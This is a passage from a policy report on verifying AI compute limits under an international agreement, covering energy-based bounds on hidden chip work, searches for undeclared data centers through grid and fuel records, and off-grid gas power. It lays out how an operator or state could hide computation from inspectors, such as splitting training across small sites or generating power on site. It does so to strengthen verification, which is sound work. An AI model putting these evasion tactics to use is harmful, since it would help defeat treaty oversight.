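The last reduction rules out the overhead of a chip that hasn't started any program, since a chip that is computing can't be in that state. This narrows the range of possible overhead from 41.2 W to 31.3 W. Trusted on-site measurement of the overhead would narrow it to about 8.5 W and halve the bound again, to 0.030.

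### If the hidden work uses the declared format

A verifier could instead assume that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, like the declared work. The hidden work then loses its speed advantage, and each operation takes at least 0.76 picojoules instead of 0.51. The bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66, or to 0.23 if the verifier can also re-run the declared work at a known clock speed. These figures can't be combined with the 0.071 above, because the assumptions behind both change the estimated energy per hidden operation.

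Kimpson and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that 8-bit integers are unsuitable for training a leading model from scratch. That is fair for the A100, but newer chips support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which most leading training runs probably already use. An agreement that covers current hardware shouldn't rely on the 0.66 figure.

For NVIDIA's newer B200, *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) lists peak rates of 2,250 trillion 16-bit and 4,500 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations a second, so γ is still 2. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured another doubling in speed from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, so γ would be 4 if hidden 4-bit work were useful. With the other A100 values unchanged, the formula would then give a bound of about 1.56. A 4-bit operation should also take less energy, which would change those values and raise the bound further.

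### How far the result reaches

These figures are for one older chip, the A100. The formula should apply to other chips, but its inputs have to be measured again for each. Evidence that data values also affect power on the H100 suggests that the underlying problem isn't limited to the A100.

1.16 is not a safe upper limit for a data center. The formula overstates the hidden work if no real job can combine all the favourable values, but other parts of the study probably understate it. The researchers weren't allowed to control the clock speed, which stayed within about 3% throughout the main tests, but an operator could vary it much more. Widening the range of energy per operation by the assumed voltage factor of 1.5 would raise the bound to roughly 1.3 to 1.5, depending on which end of the range moved.

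The energy readings also came from a counter inside the chip, which a verifier couldn't trust at an operator's site. Readings from a meter on the power cable would include conversion losses, and perhaps cooling, which makes the overhead less certain. A 3% uncertainty in the reference accelerator's 1.7 kW at the site meter is 51 W per chip, more than the 41.2 W range measured on the A100.

No version of the bound covers a whole facility. Multiplying the result for one chip by the number of chips gives only a rough estimate, because the operator can choose how to spread its declared work over thousands of chips and which formats to use on each. These choices are deliberate, so their effects won't average out across chips as random differences might.

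The bound uses only the total energy, but a verifier could also use how power changed over time. Real chips can't change their power arbitrarily fast, and a model of these limits might rule out some combinations of declared and hidden work. Changes in power can also reveal the kind of work, through the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for or the comparison with declared work that Kimpson tested, but neither method measures how many operations ran.

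### The case for compute accounting

Baker and colleagues were more hopeful about power readings in 2025. They thought it might be possible to relate power to operations with "small error bars, for any given workload". Baker also co-wrote the later paper on the bound, and the two papers are compatible. A verifier that knows what a chip was doing can measure the energy per operation for that work. But the bound is large because the verifier doesn't know what the hidden work was or how efficiently the declared work ran.

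Baker and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They expected that a reading might only narrow the computing down to a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was answering requests. The operator would then have to show results that matched one of the options. They point out that this can fail when the verifier checks each server separately. Suppose one server could have done either 100 operations of type A or 200 of type B, and another either 200 of type A or 100 of type B. The operator could declare 100 operations on each server when each had really done 200. Their remedy is to reject combinations of declarations that waste capacity across the whole site.

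One version of their proposal, the chip-hour comparison described earlier, uses the power reading only to show that a chip was busy, so the energy per operation matters much less.

Counting hours in this way could tighten the capacity limit. Suppose the declared 16-bit work uses 40% of a chip's capacity, and the verifier is confident that no training software can exceed 50% of peak speed. The declared work then needs at least 80% of the period. Hidden 8-bit training in the remaining 20%, also at half of peak speed, would use 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 of capacity. The limit based on peak speeds would allow about 1.1 times capacity.

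The 50% figure is the weak point. If the operator's software can reach 60%, the declared work needs only two-thirds of the period, and the possible hidden work doubles to 0.4 of capacity. A verifier would need good evidence about the best software in use, but operators have commercial reasons to keep that software secret.

The bound also assumes that the declared work really ran. To test this, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier pick random pairs of saved snapshots from a training run, repeat the training between them, and check whether the results roughly match. An operator could still produce matching results with less computing than it declared, for example by running a job once and claiming to have repeated it. Baker and colleagues therefore also suggest searching for duplicate jobs and checking the code for calculations that serve no purpose. The second check seems harder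 to them, and they note that researchers have done only limited tests of methods for detecting faked training records.

Re-running work and accounting for energy or hours also depend on each other. One protection against a faked training record is that the operator shouldn't have enough spare computing to prepare it, but the verifier needs the accounting to know how much was spare. The accounting, in turn, relies on re-running to check that the declared work was done. If a tenth of the declared work in the 40% example never ran, that would free at least 4% of the chip's time at peak speed, enough for 8-bit work equal to another 0.08 of capacity.

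Baker and colleagues suggest that sensors outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. They expect such a share to be easiest to tolerate early in an agreement's life. Later, as clusters grow and developers learn to train capable models with fewer operations, the same percentage would be enough to train a more capable model.

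## Finding undeclared data centers from grid records

Every check described so far starts from a declaration, so inspectors have no sealed meter or chip count to work from when a data center is hidden. But unless the site generates its own power, a utility had to connect it and probably bills it. Inspectors can therefore start with the records of every large customer and rule out those whose electricity use they can explain.

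### The search

The first step is to obtain utilities' connection and billing records. Connection records show where each large customer is, when the utility connected it and how much power it may draw. Billing records show how much electricity it used, and modern meters also store hourly or quarter-hourly readings. Customers' names are less helpful because developers can hide behind holding companies. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how American developers do this for as long as possible, and gives the example of Meta's Wildcat LLC.

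Next, the inspectors list the large, steady loads. They can measure steadiness by the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. A data center that peaks at 10 MW and averages 9 MW has a load factor of 90%, while an office complex with the same peak might average only 4 MW. An operator could try to stay off this list by halving its load for 12 hours a day, but it would lose about a quarter of its computing. It could also split its supply among several accounts, so inspectors should add up the loads of all accounts at one address or on one line.

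The third step is to remove the loads that have an explanation. Inspectors can match declared data centers by meter number and compare a factory's electricity use with its output. A hidden site is most likely to escape at this step, because a convincing cover story takes it off the list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has been turned into a data center.

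Cryptocurrency mines deserve the same suspicion. The EIA has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. According to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, American mining companies such as CleanSpark and MARA are converting their grid connections to AI data centers. If an operator did this secretly and kept the same steady load, the mine's electricity bills would show nothing unusual.

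Finally, inspectors visit the remaining sites. This is much easier than checking what a known data center is computing, because anyone who walks into a large data center can recognize it at once. Inspectors can therefore rule out a false lead with one visit rather than a long investigation.

### Who can do this

The host state can search all the grid records in its territory, because it can order its utilities to hand them over. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, each government first finds the undeclared computing in its own territory, and the other parties then check that it has not missed or hidden any. The search mostly takes effort, but the check is harder because a government that is hiding a site can delete it from the customer list before sharing the list.

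Deleting a customer from the billing records still leaves a gap between the substation total and the sum of the other customers' readings, so foreign inspectors should ask for substation totals as well as bills. Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data fairly readily because it is less sensitive than most intelligence. That seems optimistic for a complete list of large customers, which would include military bases and weapons factories.

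Without the host state's help, a foreign government can't work through the list in order. It could try the stolen grid data or measuring devices that Wasil and colleagues propose, but they don't explain how such devices would work or how small a load they could detect. Satellite images are more practical. Scher and colleagues point out that even public ones show the transmission lines that serve smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as a very large data center. A state could bury the line, but the digging would be slow and visible. An analyst could follow each large line to its end and check what it supplies. This shows roughly how much power a site could draw, but not how much it uses.

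### How the search weakens as sites shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten work through the search at three sizes, assuming 1 kW per H100. The data center counts come from the same Pilz and Heim estimates as before.

| Facility | Load | Data centers worldwide above this size | Other customers with steady loads | Cooling equipment visible outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines, large hospitals | Cooling towers or large chillers |
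| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges | Air-cooled chillers |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

A utility can easily see a steady 10 MW load, but the load's size alone doesn't show that the customer is running AI. At 1 MW, the customer could also be a hotel, supermarket or cold store. At 0.1 MW, the candidates include millions of American businesses, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that power readings can't distinguish a data center from them.

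Their figure of 1 kW per chip is lower than the reference accelerator's 1.7 kW at the site meter. At 1.7 kW per chip, a 10 MW site holds about 6,000 H100s. If it held Rubin chips instead, it could have the 16-bit capacity of about 16,000 H100s. It is therefore better to describe what a search can find in megawatts than in numbers of chips.

Scher and colleagues also use a threshold of 10,000 H100s. They rate power monitoring as very useful for international checks on clusters of at least that size, but do not rate it as useful for smaller ones. They rate it only "somewhat useful" for a government searching its own territory, even for the largest clusters, presumably because sales records and mandatory reporting are better sources.

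The draft treaty's timetable leaves little time for a search. Governments would have to register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. These deadlines roughly match how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days and 100 would take about 117. Monthly electricity bills would arrive too late for the day-10 deadline, so the search would have to use records from before the agreement.

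### False leads

Even a good screening test produces many false leads when hidden sites are rare. Suppose a country has five hidden data centers of a given size among a much larger number of unexplained steady loads, and the test catches four of the five but wrongly flags 5% of the other loads. The numbers of candidates below are invented, but they grow roughly as Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

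| Size | Unexplained steady loads | False leads | Inspections per hidden site found | Error rate needed to keep false leads to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1,000 | 50 | about 14 | 50% |
| 1 MW | 20,000 | 1,000 | about 250 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 MW | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | about 12,500 | 0.05% |

An inspectorate that can visit several hundred sites a year could finish the 10 MW search in a few months, but it would need a better test for the 1 MW search. The 0.1 MW search would be infeasible unless the test were a hundred times more accurate, but accuracy is likely to fall at that size because the useful clues disappear.

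False leads also cause political problems. A government that has opened 50 factories to foreign inspectors who found nothing may refuse the next request. Inspectors should therefore visit the strongest leads first, and include some sites chosen at random so that a visit doesn't amount to an accusation.

### Covert mining in Malaysia and Iran

Illegal cryptocurrency mining provides the best available evidence on how well states find hidden computers on their own grids. Mining machines run day and night, give off a lot of heat and need cheap electricity, which many operators steal.

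Malaysia's energy ministry told Parliament that 13,827 premises had illegally used electricity for cryptocurrency mining between 2020 and August 2025, costing the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, RM4.57 billion, or about $1.1 billion (Eng, *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*). A deputy minister has since put the loss at RM700 million a year (Malay Mail, *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister*, 2026). A telecoms expert told DW that the total was probably a lower bound because it covers only premises investigators found and inspected.

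Eng reports that Tenaga built a database of suspect premises and their owners and tenants, installed smart meters and began testing meters on local transformers. A transformer meter measures the total electricity supplied to a neighborhood, so it can reveal theft that bypasses a customer's meter. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes a search in which drones checked for unexpected heat above shops and abandoned houses, and police carried handheld sensors. Some residents complained about strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the sound of their machines.

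How long the sites ran is less clear. In July 2026, police in Johor caught one group that had been operating for about a month, with 71 machines in three houses and a shop (Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026)). That group cost the utility about RM17,000 per building in a month. National losses average about RM330,000 per premises, which would take 20 months to reach at the Johor rate. Raids across the country from 2022 to May 2026 found an average of 25 machines each, compared with 18 per building in Johor, and adjusting for this difference lowers the estimate to about 14 months. A few very large thefts could distort this average, but it suggests that many sites ran for about a year. By comparison, one thousand reference accelerators would need only 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

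Iran's figures are worse. The state power company, Tavanir, said it had seized more than 240,000 machines in three years, which together drew about 800 MW (Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (2025)). IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) cites estimates that three times as many were still running. Other official figures for active machines range from about 427,000, in WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining*, to more than 900,000. Depending on which figure is right, Iran had found between a fifth and just over a third of the machines. The reports don't give running times for individual sites.

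Tavanir could estimate the total electricity used by illegal miners much better than it could locate their machines. During an internet outage in 2025, national demand fell by 2,400 MW, and the company attributed the drop to illegal mining machines going offline (Iran International). An outage also disrupts other businesses, so mining may have accounted for only part of the drop. The government used other methods to find individual sites, including enlisting spies to look for machines in places from homes to mosques, according to Fortune (2021).

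The sites were small, which partly explains why so many escaped detection. The 1,620 farms that Iran closed in the 18 months to January 2021 drew 250 MW in total (CoinDesk (2021)), or about 150 kW each. The 104 farms that WANA reports in Tehran Province averaged 32 kW. If Malaysian machines drew about 3.3 kW each, the average in Iran, a typical Malaysian raid found a load of about 80 kW. All of these loads are near the bottom row of the table, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to fail.

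A large AI site should be much easier to find than a typical cryptocurrency mine. Mining machines work independently, so a miner can put twenty of them in a rented house. AI training needs fast connections between chips, which is a strong reason to keep thousands of them together.

But many of the Malaysian miners were found because they stole electricity, which left a gap in the utility's accounts and gave the utility a reason to investigate. A hidden AI site could avoid this by posing as a cold store and paying full price. The Malaysian and Iranian governments also wanted to find the mines, while a state that was violating a treaty would be protecting its own site. Cutting the internet wouldn't expose the site either, since a training run can continue without an outside connection.

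### What images add

Satellite images can help where the grid records are ambiguous. A 10 MW data center's cooling equipment stands out because the building is so small. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A 1 MW site needs only chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

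A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer fits this pattern. His data center classifier found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Thermal images can show whether a building is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a blog post by a company that sells satellite monitoring, concluded that a 50 MW building at the Vineland campus was not operating, although its cooling equipment was installed and its reported start date was October 2025. An inspector searching for hidden sites could compare a building's heat with its electricity bill, since a hot roof and a small bill suggest a false meter reading or an unmetered supply.

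The most useful leads are probably sites where satellite images and grid records disagree. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building is easier than putting it underground or underwater, because the equipment can arrive in normal shipments and nobody notices the staff. The building might look like a warehouse in satellite images, but a steady draw of 12 MW would make it a high priority for inspection.

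Koopmanschap and Barten treat power records and images as independent evidence, so combining them narrows the list more than either does alone. If images cleared 90% of the innocent customers flagged by the power test, the 1,000 false leads in the 1 MW example would fall to 100. The real improvement would be smaller, because other large, steady power users also tend to have large cooling systems. Requiring both signals would also miss more hidden sites. If each test independently catches 80% of them, only 64% would be caught by both.

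Images are much less useful when nobody knows where to look. Epoch AI's catalog covers sites with only about 15% of the world's leading AI chips, although it deliberately focuses on large facilities. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. Most of their owners aren't trying to deceive an inspector, but a state that was could also hide the heat, for example by pumping it into a lake or the sea, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Baker and colleagues expect that a well-hidden site with strict security would be hard to find through either inspections or images, and add that suppliers of specialised equipment other than chips might reveal one.

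### Splitting the work among small sites

Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator can avoid the whole search by splitting a training run among small sites. In their example, 20 data centers share 100,000 H100s and each draws about 6 MW, which they consider too little for power to be a useful way of finding secret sites. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but they argue that a state determined to cheat could easily afford even a hypothetical 30% increase in cost.

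Illegal mining shows how widely a state could spread undeclared computing if training could be split among sites that small. A site drawing 80 kW can run about 50 reference accelerators. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year needs about 8,000, which would take 160 such sites. Malaysia found more than 13,000 illegal mining premises in less than six years. Nobody has shown that 160 sites of this size could train a leading model together, and ordinary internet connections would probably be too slow, so twenty sites with good connections are a more realistic threat.

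Splitting also creates a risk for the cheater, because finding any one site would prove the violation. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding each of 20 sites, and the chances are independent, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. With 160 sites and a 1% chance of finding each, they still have an 80% chance. The network connections, suppliers and staff of a discovered site might then lead inspectors to the others. The chance of finding at least one site is lower if they all use the same disguise, since a disguise that fools inspectors once will probably fool them again.

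Chip records can limit how much inspectors have to look for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. At 1 kW each, those would draw about 1 GW. They could fill at most 100 sites of 10 MW, a manageable number to search for, but up to 10,000 sites of 0.1 MW, which would be too many.

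## Power that no utility measures

A search of grid records relies on utility connections, but a growing number of data centers run without one and generate their own power, usually from gas. Engineers call this *behind-the-meter* supply because the electricity is generated on the customer's side of the utility's meter and never passes through it.

The best reason to trust electricity readings is that the utility is independent of the operator. That independent check is lost when an operator generates its own power, because nobody else bills for the electricity or keeps a second record of it. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a site in Virginia that Vantage Data Centers has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, because the local utility couldn't connect it for years. The utility's records for that site would show almost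 no consumption.

Some operators instead buy power from a separate company that runs a plant next door. Like a utility, that company has a reason to accurately measure what it sells, but its measurements may not be very independent if the operator is its only customer.

### How common it has become

Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* (February 2026) is the source of a much-quoted count of 46 American data centers with 56 GW of planned behind-the-meter capacity. Cleanview compiled the count from permits, site plans and equipment orders, and did not limit it to capacity already running. About three-quarters of the generating equipment that Cleanview could identify would burn gas.

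The total has since doubled. Michael Thomas, Cleanview's chief executive, counted 59 data centers in the mid-2026 edition of *Bypassing the Grid*. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives newer figures, partly from Cleanview.

| Date | Announced | Operating | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 56 GW | not given | not given |
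| Mid-2026 | about 90 GW | about 2 GW | about 1.1 GW |
| Autumn 2026 | over 115 GW | 4.9 GW | 15.8 GW |

The last figure is uncertain. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled between June and October, which would make it only 4 or 5 GW. The 15.8 GW figure may rest on a looser definition of "under construction".

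Most of the announced plants may never be built. But the 4.9 GW already operating could, if none of it were kept in reserve, power almost 3 million reference accelerators, which could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a day.

Developers have a legitimate reason to generate power on site. A grid connection can take seven years, and Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year, so it pays to start early even with expensive, inefficient generators. Inspectors therefore can't treat on-site power as a sign of cheating.

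### The turbines in Memphis

The best-documented case is Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's xAI built in South Memphis in 2024. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reports that it ran partly on gas turbines, fed by a gas main that xAI built. The county health department required no air permit because the turbines were temporary. Officials cited an exemption of up to 364 days, according to Fortune (2025). A lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that no such exemption exists for turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway.

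xAI applied for permits about six months after it started running as many as 35 turbines, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. The application covered only 15 permanent turbines, and the health department told the SELC that the temporary ones were not relevant to it (Memphis Flyer). Anyone who relied on the application would have missed more than half of the machines.

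Some of the turbines were visible from a public road, but outsiders and officials disagreed about how many were running. In April 2025 the SELC released thermal images showing that xAI had been operating more than 30 (Floodlight, *'A different set of rules'*). All 35 turbines together could produce up to 421 MW (De Chant, 2025, *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*), enough for about 250,000 reference accelerators. That figure is their capacity, and nobody outside the company could calculate the energy they produced from a few thermal images, because each image shows only which turbines were hot at one moment.

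In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines, and xAI removed the other 20. The permit also requires xAI to keep operating records. Until then, residents had relied on occasional thermal images, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*.

By then xAI was preparing to do much the same for Colossus 2. Its turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data center and across a state line. Mississippi's regulator told xAI that it needed no permits because turbines on trailers were "mobile" and "temporary". The civil rights group NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined 495 MW. By October there were 69, and the regulator had let some of them run five months beyond the usual 12 months (Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*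 (2026)). The state has also approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines, and xAI plans to remove the temporary ones by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026).

On 30 October a federal judge ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources and let the lawsuit proceed, but she has not decided whether xAI broke the law (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). The Justice Department had tried to end the case, calling the data center a matter of national security. The judge refused, and a month later the government asked to appeal that refusal (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026).

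Inspectors under an AI agreement could lose track of generators in the same way. The agreement should require operators to declare every generator that can supply the site, including those that are rented, mobile or on someone else's land. It also can't depend on the host government to enforce that rule, since officials in Tennessee and Mississippi accepted the exemptions and the federal government sided with the operator. A government that tells its own courts a data center is vital to its security would probably tell foreign inspectors the same.

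### What the Texas pause left out

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the ERCOT grid and paused approvals until the audit was finished. About 300 large projects faced delays (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). Projects that planned to supply all their own power could carry on, because the order applied only to projects in the grid's queue.

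Abbott closed this gap on 21 September by halting all state environmental permits for data centers, whether or not they wanted a grid connection (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance*, 2026). After the order, campaigners found that the state was still clearing some construction permits. The regulator suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

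The permit pause ended in November. Within days, Texas approved about 5 GW of new on-site gas plants, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. One permit allows 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW at a campus for OpenAI.

A treaty that required declarations only from grid customers would have the same gap as the August order.

### What the fuel shows

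An operator that avoids the electricity utility still has to get fuel from somewhere. Generators turn only part of a fuel's heat into electricity:

fuel heat = electricity ÷ efficiency

To supply a 1 GW load, gas generators at 40% efficiency need 2.5 GW of heat, or 60 GWh a day. A cubic foot of pipeline gas releases about 0.3 kWh, so the site burns about 200 million cubic feet a day, around 0.2% of US gas consumption. A 10 MW load needs a hundredth as much, or 2 million cubic feet a day.

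| Supply | For a 1 GW load | For a 10 MW load |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline gas | 200 million cubic feet a day, on a large pipeline connection | 2 million cubic feet a day, as much as more than 10,000 American homes |
| Diesel by road | 6 million litres a day, or about 200 tankers | 60,000 litres a day, or about two tankers |
| Liquefied gas by road | About 240 tankers a day | Two or three tankers a day |

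A gas pipeline company could not overlook a 1 GW customer, because it has to schedule the deliveries and may have to build a new branch line or add compressors. Supplying that much fuel by road would take a tanker every seven minutes. At 10 MW, the local gas distributor would still notice the customer, but it would look like a factory with a large boiler. Supplying 10 MW by road would take two tankers a day, which would attract little attention at an industrial site.

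The least reliable part of the calculation is the generator's efficiency. One maker of large gas engines reports an efficiency of about 54% when a second stage recovers the waste heat. National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze* puts that at roughly 90% of what modern turbines achieve. The fuel that yields 1 GW at 40% would yield 1.35 GW at 54%. A verifier who assumed 40% would miss 350 MW, enough for about 210,000 reference accelerators. Fuel records are therefore far less precise than an electricity meter unless the verifier knows what kind of generator burned the fuel. Air permits can help, because they often list the model and capacity of each turbine.

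Permits are much less informative about consumption. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, describes a 7.65 GW gas plant with 35 turbines that Amazon plans in West Texas, initially without a grid connection. Its permit allows 33 million tons of carbon dioxide. Burning gas releases about 0.18 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat, so a plant of that size would emit about 33 million US tons if it ran at full power all year at 40% efficiency. The limit therefore appears to be based on the plant's capacity, and it would be the same if Amazon used a tenth of the power.

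Monitors in the exhaust stacks are more useful because they measure emissions hour by hour. The verifier can use the carbon dioxide readings to calculate how much heat the plant produced and then how much electricity it generated. Large American power stations that sell electricity already report hourly emissions and output to the Environmental Protection Agency. A plant that a company runs only for its own servers may not have to report, so a treaty would have to require the monitors.

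### Declared, undeclared and hidden generators

How well this evidence can replace the utility's meter depends on what the operator has declared.

| Situation | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared site, declared generators | Sealed meters on the generators, checked against gas bills | The state may control the gas supplier |
| Declared site, undeclared generators | Fuel deliveries, gas connections, thermal images and inspections | Trailers can leave before inspectors arrive |
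| Hidden site with its own supply | Pipeline records, and exhaust heat seen from the air | Small sites resemble factories |

The verifier can put a sealed meter on each declared generator's output cable and enter the total in the energy balance as on-site generation. The gas company's bills provide a second record. Suppose the meters at a site record 72 GWh in a 30-day month, an average of 100 MW. At 40% efficiency, the generators should have burned about 600 million cubic feet of gas. If the gas bill shows 660 million, the extra fuel could have produced another 10 MW, enough for about 6,000 reference accelerators.

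The generators' efficiency might also have dropped to about 36%, which can happen when turbines run in hot weather or at part load. To check this, the inspector could run the generators for a day at a known output, read the gas meter, and repeat the test in another season. If lower efficiency doesn't explain all the gas used, the inspector would have to look for an unmetered generator on the same gas line.

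A utility's reading can be accurate and still leave out part of the load if a declared site has undeclared generators. The operator in the model declaration says it runs its 35 MW of backup diesel generators only for tests. Half an hour of testing a month at full load would use about 4,400 litres of fuel. Running 10 MW of accelerators around the clock would use 1.8 million litres a month, about 400 times as much. Inspectors could notice that difference from rough fuel records, but they need records from the fuel supplier as well as the operator, who could leave out most of the deliveries.

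A new gas main would be just as revealing at a campus that had declared only diesel backups. Thermal images can confirm that generators are hot when they are supposed to be off. The images are more useful if the operator can't predict when someone will take them, since a trailer-mounted turbine can be hauled away within days. An inspector who finds an empty concrete pad should ask what stood there and look for cables and gas pipes that end at it.

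A search of electricity records would miss a hidden site that generates its own power, but such a site is easier to see from above. A grid-powered data center releases only the heat of the electricity it uses, because a distant power station releases the rest of the fuel's heat. A 1 GW site with its own gas plant releases all 2.5 GW of its fuel's heat, much of it in exhaust at several hundred degrees. The site would also look unusual for a power station, because no transmission line would carry its output away.

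Open records have helped analysts identify such sites. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) describes how Cleanview used air permits, construction permits and satellite images of the cleared land to link the West Texas plant to Amazon before the company confirmed the link. A state hiding a site from treaty inspectors would not publish the permits. It could also take gas straight from a well, upstream of any pipeline company's meter. Inspectors would then have only satellite images and whatever they could learn about sales of turbines and engines, which come from a few manufacturers.

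A 10 MW site is much harder to find. It releases about 25 MW of heat, which is unremarkable on an industrial estate, and its engines would not stand out among those of a food plant or an oil field. An operator could therefore hide a small site effectively by generating its power there, because this would remove the one record that would otherwise make the site suspicious.

### Solar panels and batteries

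Solar power uses no fuel that could be traced, but the panels take up a lot of land. In a sunny place they produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so a steady 10 MW load needs at least 40 MW of panels. At about 2.5 hectares per megawatt, they would cover a square kilometre. A 1 GW load would need about 100 square kilometres, nearly the area of Paris. The site would also need batteries for nights and cloudy weather, and in practice more panels to charge them.

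Solar power is fairly easy to check because an analyst can measure the panels in a satellite image and calculate the most electricity they could have produced. One hectare of panels averages about 0.1 MW, enough for 60 reference accelerators. If the panels have no visible line to the grid and no obvious customer, the analyst would have good reason to look at nearby buildings. Off-grid solar is a minor concern for now. Cleanview found that almost none of the developers in its first report planned to build renewables in the short term.

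Batteries only move energy from one hour to another. The model campus has 10 MWh of storage, enough to run it for about 20 minutes. Even if the batteries started April full and ended it empty, they would add only 0.05% to the 21.6 GWh the site drew from the grid. Batteries therefore can't explain a large gap in a monthly energy balance, but they can make hourly readings misleading by charging at one time and supplying servers at another.

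Batteries also waste some of the energy that passes through them, often 10 to 15%, and an operator could exaggerate this loss to hide computing. If a battery takes in 100 MWh a day and the operator claims a loss of 25% when the true figure is 12%, the hidden 13 MWh a day could run about 325 reference accelerators. Metering both charging and discharging would establish the true loss within a few weeks.

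An operator could in theory charge batteries elsewhere and truck them in. A shipping container holds about 5 MWh of batteries, so a 10 MW site would need 48 containers a day, which is far more conspicuous than two tankers of diesel.

### Data centers at power stations

Wasil and colleagues describe evading detection by putting a data center inside a power station. This is harder to detect than adding generators to a data center. The station already has fuel deliveries, cooling equipment and a lot of waste heat, so images would show nothing unusual. A data center can also stand next to the station and draw power before it reaches the grid's meter.

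Inspectors can still do the sum from the station's side:

power to the data center = total generation − the station's own use − exports to the grid

Suppose a station generates 1,000 MW, uses 50 MW for its own pumps and fans, and exports 700 MW. The data center should be receiving 250 MW. If it has declared only 200 MW, the undeclared 50 MW could power 30,000 reference accelerators.

The export figure is the most trustworthy of these because the grid company pays for the electricity and has its own meter. Total generation comes from the station's meters, which the verifier can check against fuel use. A small data center's consumption could still be hidden in the station's own use, and the fuel check could miss under-recorded generation. Suppose a gas-fired power station burns 2.5 GW of fuel and generates 1,000 MW. If someone diverted 10 MW and recorded only 990 MW, the station's efficiency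 would appear to fall from 40% to 39.6%, which ordinary wear or a warm week could explain. Inspectors should therefore put a sealed meter directly on any cable to a data center, and trace the cables that supposedly feed pumps and fans.

The calculation works better for some power stations than others. Coal's heat content varies between deliveries, and stockpiles make it hard to tell how much a station burned in a given month. At a hydroelectric dam, the verifier can estimate generation from the water flow and the height of the drop. Nuclear stations have the most detailed records, because the IAEA already expects operators of safeguarded reactors to log total heat output. If the state agreed to share that log, an AI inspectorate could use it to check how much electricity the station generated. But the United States and China have nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections only at facilities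 they choose to offer, so no inspectors check the logs at many of the reactors that might power their largest data centers.
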